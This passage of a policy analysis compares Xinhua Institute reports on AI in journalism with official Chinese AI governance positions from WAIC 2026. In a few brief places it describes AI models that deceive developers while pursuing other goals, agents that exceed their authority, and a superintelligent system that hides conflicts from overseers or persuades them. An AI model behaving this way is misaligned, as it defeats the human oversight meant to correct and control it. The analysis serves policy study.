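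False information, lost trust and the AI divide are prominent in both reports. In both, the institute calls for ethical use and international cooperation while encouraging newsrooms to use more AI, and it assigns most of the work to the media rather than to AI developers.

### Technical AI safety

AI safety researchers study other dangers. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Another is deception, in which a model appears to follow its developers' wishes while pursuing something else. Researchers also study whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Proposed safeguards include testing models before release and limiting development of the most dangerous ones.

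The institute discussed the misuse of AI at length, by which it meant forgery and the manipulation of opinion. It also warned that chatbots invent facts, though these are errors rather than deliberate deception. According to 陈 and colleagues, it wanted the media to protect the public's "cognitive security" (认知安全), which roughly means keeping people's beliefs safe from falsehood.

The institute came closest to discussing loss of control when it described how AI is becoming more independent. In the opening chapter of the 2026 report, it wrote that machines had grown from tools that follow single instructions into actors that can understand intentions and plan. As evidence, it cited METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing, which safety researchers use to judge when AI might become hard to oversee. The institute instead drew a conclusion about publishing, that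 people and machines now build the public information space together.

Xinhua's summaries of the 2024 report do not cover loss of control, deceptive models, cyberattacks, biological weapons, testing before release or limits on development. Neither do the 2026 report's introduction, opening chapter and list of headings, nor Xinhua's accounts of its later chapters. Summaries and headings leave things out, so either report could still touch on these subjects in passing, but they are unlikely to be main themes.

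These omissions are understandable, since the institute was writing about journalism for a meeting of news organisations, and few readers would expect such a report to cover biological weapons. AI safety can be discussed publicly in China. Three days before the institute released its 2026 report, speakers at an official forum in Wuzhen discussed automated cyberattacks, liability for agents' actions and shared standards for safety tests (费, 2026, *乌镇“网事”丨以良法善治 护航智能向善*). A research centre at Tsinghua University had also covered AI safety, human-level AI and military uses in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays on relations between China and the United States.

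This explanation works less well for agents, which the institute encouraged newsrooms to use. An agent with access to a reporter's files could expose a confidential source if it went beyond its instructions. In 刘 (2026), *深度伪造，怎么破？*, a Tsinghua computer scientist listed agents that exceed their authority among current risks and called for stricter testing before AI enters important fields such as education and medicine. Newsrooms that handle secret documents have a similar need for testing. The institute may have discussed this need under professional standards, but it does not appear in Xinhua's coverage of the report.

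## How do the reports compare with the Chinese government's own positions?

Chinese leaders have publicly discussed some of the dangers that the Xinhua Institute left out, including loss of control. On most other subjects, the institute's 2026 report stays close to official positions and in places repeats them word for word.

### The official position

China has set out its position mainly in four texts. It issued the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and resubmitted it two years later to a UN panel on science and technology, in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025). It released the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at WAIC in July 2025, and the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf published the English text as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at WAIC in person for the first time, and the Chinese hosts issued a 15-point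 chair's statement, which gives the host's account of the meeting and does not bind the other countries present.

All four texts pair development with security. Development means spreading AI through the economy, which officials call "AI Plus". Security covers risks from data leaks to misuse by terrorists. In the 2023 Initiative, China proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and said AI must always remain under human control. Xi (2026) repeated the demand for human control in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* and called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

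In DigiChina's forum of outside specialists, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS described this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubted that it reflected many safety researchers' concern about AI systems with the wrong goals. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

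China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI across borders. In 2023 it supported talks on a new international institution within the UN framework. In 2025 it backed two more modest bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented a report that 40 experts had written in three months, according to Xinhua News Agency. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

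China also promises practical help to developing countries. Xi offered them 5,000 training places over five years, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and centres for applying AI with six groups of countries, including the African Union. The offer also includes open-source models, which users can adapt without paying for access to a company's service. DigiChina reported that Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China saw a strategic motive too, because the popularity of Chinese open models is a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

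Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but the phrase probably refers to American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The 2023 Initiative contains a similar complaint about exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

### A new organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a permanent institution for part of this programme. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in June 2026 that China was speeding up preparations for it, according to *Science and Technology Daily*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a month later, as Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reported.

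In the chair's statement, the hosts described WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI, open to every country. They want it to help the global South develop, use and govern AI. They mentioned no power to inspect models or set binding limits, so WAICO looks more like a development agency than a regulator. The hosts also warned that global AI governance is fragmented. WAICO could make this worse by adding another organisation.

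Thome wrote in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) that outsiders still knew little about WAICO or how it would fit into China's wider plans. Schaefer thought WAICO's offer was more attractive than those of earlier Chinese-led technology bodies, but wanted to see a broader range of countries join before calling it a success.

### Xi's words in the 2026 report

The institute's 2026 report opens with a sentence from Xi's speech. Xi said that AI innovation was more active than ever, and that new technologies were releasing enormous power and bringing opportunities and challenges for governance. The institute used his Chinese wording without quotation marks, leaving out only the first two clauses, which were about worldwide change and a new technological revolution.

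It then named the speech, praised it as a comprehensive and systematic account of China's position, and included Xi's closing line in the praise. A day later, 陈 and colleagues credited part of the borrowed sentence to the institute, as something its report had "pointed out". Readers who did not know the speech would think Xi's words were the institute's own finding.

The 2024 report also drew on official language. Its slogans "people first" and "AI for good" are principles in the 2023 Initiative. The report warned about opinion manipulation, and in the Initiative China had also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' affairs. The Shanghai Declaration, which WAIC issued three months before the report, also included a promise to combat such manipulation.

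By 2026 both the government and the institute had changed their emphasis. Neither Xi nor the chair's statement mentioned disinformation, and the institute's headings and announcements no longer referred to information warfare, though fabricated content remained a main subject. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the institute consulted the latest official texts when choosing its themes.

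### Point by point

| Official position | Treatment in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Development alongside security | Repeated as opportunities and challenges, then applied to newsrooms |
| Help for developing countries | Repeated as a concern about the AI divide |
| Open-source models | Repeated, with download figures for Chinese models |
| Respect for different civilisations | Applied to the media as "bridge-builders" |
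| Central role for the UN | No counterpart |
| Human control of AI | No direct counterpart |
| Opposition to stretching "national security" | No counterpart |
| Guardrails, limits on agents and emergency response | No counterpart |

The last four rows are based on the report's introduction, opening chapter and headings, and on Xinhua's accounts of the later chapters. The later chapters themselves could mention the missing points.

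The institute was more enthusiastic about open models than the government was. It wrote only about their benefits, such as lower costs and easier adaptation to local needs. The 2025 Action Plan includes safety guidelines for open-source communities, and the hosts of WAIC 2026 wanted countries to encourage open source "in a responsible manner" (以负责任的方式). These qualifications matter because developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

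Guests at the World Media Summit raised the idea of human control. At a forum two days before the institute released its report, participants agreed that "people lead, machines assist" (人主机辅) should be a basic principle of journalism with AI, according to Xinhua. The head of the journalism school at Britain's PA Media group said the agency used AI for transcription and research but not to write finished stories. The editor of a Finnish newspaper said staff checked everything its transcription tool produced because the tool made mistakes with accents and unusual names.

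Xi called AI "a trusted tool for humanity", whereas the institute thought that machines were no longer just tools. The two statements do not contradict each other, because Xi was stating an aim and the institute was describing a trend. But the trend makes the aim harder to achieve, which the institute's opening chapter does not address.

The institute added more to the government's positions on copyright than on any other subject. In the official texts, China supports intellectual property in general terms and proposes lawful trade in training data, but it does not ask AI companies to pay news publishers. The institute made copyright protection one of five aims for the world's media. In doing so, it was speaking for its industry, which includes its parent agency.

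### Frontier models, agents and emergencies

The hosts of WAIC 2026 were more specific about dangerous AI than Xi was. In the chair's statement, they asked the world's leading AI companies to develop AI cautiously, put the necessary guardrails on large models and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) safely. They were worried about cyberattacks on finance, power, communications and transport.

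They wanted clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, along with risk warnings and records that let people trace the agents' actions. They also called for a general emergency response system of laws, technical monitoring and early warning, and for an international arrangement to respond to crises in which terrorists or criminal groups misuse AI.

These requests are still broad. The hosts did not define a guardrail, choose anyone to test the models or set a penalty for companies that refuse. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that China concentrates on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models. But Lu saw a meaningful shift, because Chinese leaders used to put safety near the end of their remarks on AI or mention it only briefly.

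The institute's nearest equivalent is its appeal to the media to help write rules for using AI, which would apply to newsrooms, not to the companies that build the models. The hosts emphasized limiting what agents can do, while the institute encouraged publishers to supply agents with content and presented agents as partners for reporters.

The official points would have been easy to adapt for journalists. A newsroom could let an agent draft a story but not publish it, log every change the agent makes, and decide in advance who withdraws a false report.

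### Does the institute explain policy or test it?

The copied sentence is good evidence that the institute explains policy rather than examines it, because a researcher who wanted to examine Xi's claims would first have to attribute them to him. The introduction and opening chapter also contain no criticism of official positions, even on topics where criticism would be natural, such as the risks of open models.

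The setting of the report's release also suggests that it is close to the government's positions. Li Shulei, head of the Party's publicity department, gave the keynote speech at the ceremony where the institute released the report. Delegates there also adopted a "Beijing Consensus" on the inclusive and responsible use of AI in the media, according to Xinhua's *7th World Media Summit opens in Beijing* (2026). Thome argues that WAIC has become an instrument for spreading China's vision of AI at home and abroad. The World Media Summit seems to serve a similar purpose among journalists.

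Explaining policy is also a normal task for Xinhua, the institute's parent agency. In August 2026, the agency published an article on the chair's statement by Yao Xu of Fudan University. According to CGAIG's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), Yao concluded that the statement's fifteen points together form a new framework for global AI governance.

In the announcement of the 2026 report, 李 and 吴 described the think tank's work as "forward-looking, strategic and reserve" research on major questions at home and abroad. "Reserve" research (储备性研究) means studies prepared before officials need them. This description allows for frank private advice but does not include public evaluation of government policy.

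Evidence that the institute gathered itself supports a reasonable case on the other side. The four official texts contain nothing like its 2024 survey of news organisations. Some of the survey's findings were inconvenient for a government that promotes AI. Only about a tenth of the media organisations were actively embracing generative AI, and most respondents wanted better regulation. In its first chatbot test, in 2023, the institute ranked two OpenAI models above every Chinese product. An organisation that only praised national achievements would have had little reason to publish that result.

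This defence is weaker for the later work, because the institute dropped the American models from its second test and in 2026 took most of its statistics from other sources. Its own data deserve more trust than its opinions, despite the problems with its samples and scoring.

The reports can also signal official priorities, but the official texts are a better guide to policy because they appear earlier. Xi's speech had been public for almost four months when the institute repeated it. The reports do indicate which priorities a state agency considers suitable for foreign journalists. In 2026 the agency chose the AI divide, open models and exchange between civilisations, and apparently not the dispute over national security.

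### Two other Chinese reports from WAIC 2026

The report on the "intelligent economy" by Xinhuanet's Shanghai branch and its university partners shows that state ties do not rule out criticism. 曹 reported that the team used a language model and other software to classify Chinese professionals' writing by subject and emotion.

The researchers found much optimism and little criticism. Awareness of risk was low in all five professional groups, from academics to investors, and more discussion of innovation tended to go with less attention to risk. Interest rose sharply when the government released a policy, then fell. Scholars, officials and industry associations produced nearly two-thirds of the material, so companies contributed a fairly small share.

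The team recommended a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses, so that a single optimistic story would not hide problems. This is mild criticism, but it concerns the kind of discussion that Xinhua itself takes part in.

The study's results describe one policy conversation better than Chinese opinion about AI as a whole, because "intelligent economy" is a government slogan. Chinese leaders introduced it in their annual work report in March 2026. People who use it are probably more favourable to official policy than those who write about AI accidents or job losses, and their interest would naturally follow government announcements.

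A Fudan University team wrote a report on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which the institute avoided discussing. CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026) summarises the report. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng led 12 researchers from several institutions, including one in Norway.

They argued that superintelligence would be a leap to a new kind of being, not an upgrade of existing software. Traditional thinking about risk would then fail, because it roughly assumes that technology changes gradually and remains a tool, and that people remain superior to it. Drawing on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, they saw the danger as part of the relationship between people and AI, not as an outside shock.

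As a remedy, the team proposed ethical contracts between people and intelligent machines. Software would monitor the contracts for conflicts and refer unresolved ones to people, and an ethics committee would ensure that humans made the final decision. The team also proposed an "Ethicist AI" to draw up the contracts, with regional trials before any global use.

The proposal has a serious gap because a system much more capable than its overseers might hide a conflict or persuade the committee to decide in its favour. A contract also offers little protection unless someone can enforce it. Still, Xi said that advanced AI should be a tool, and on the same day at the same conference, the Fudan researchers questioned whether it would remain one.
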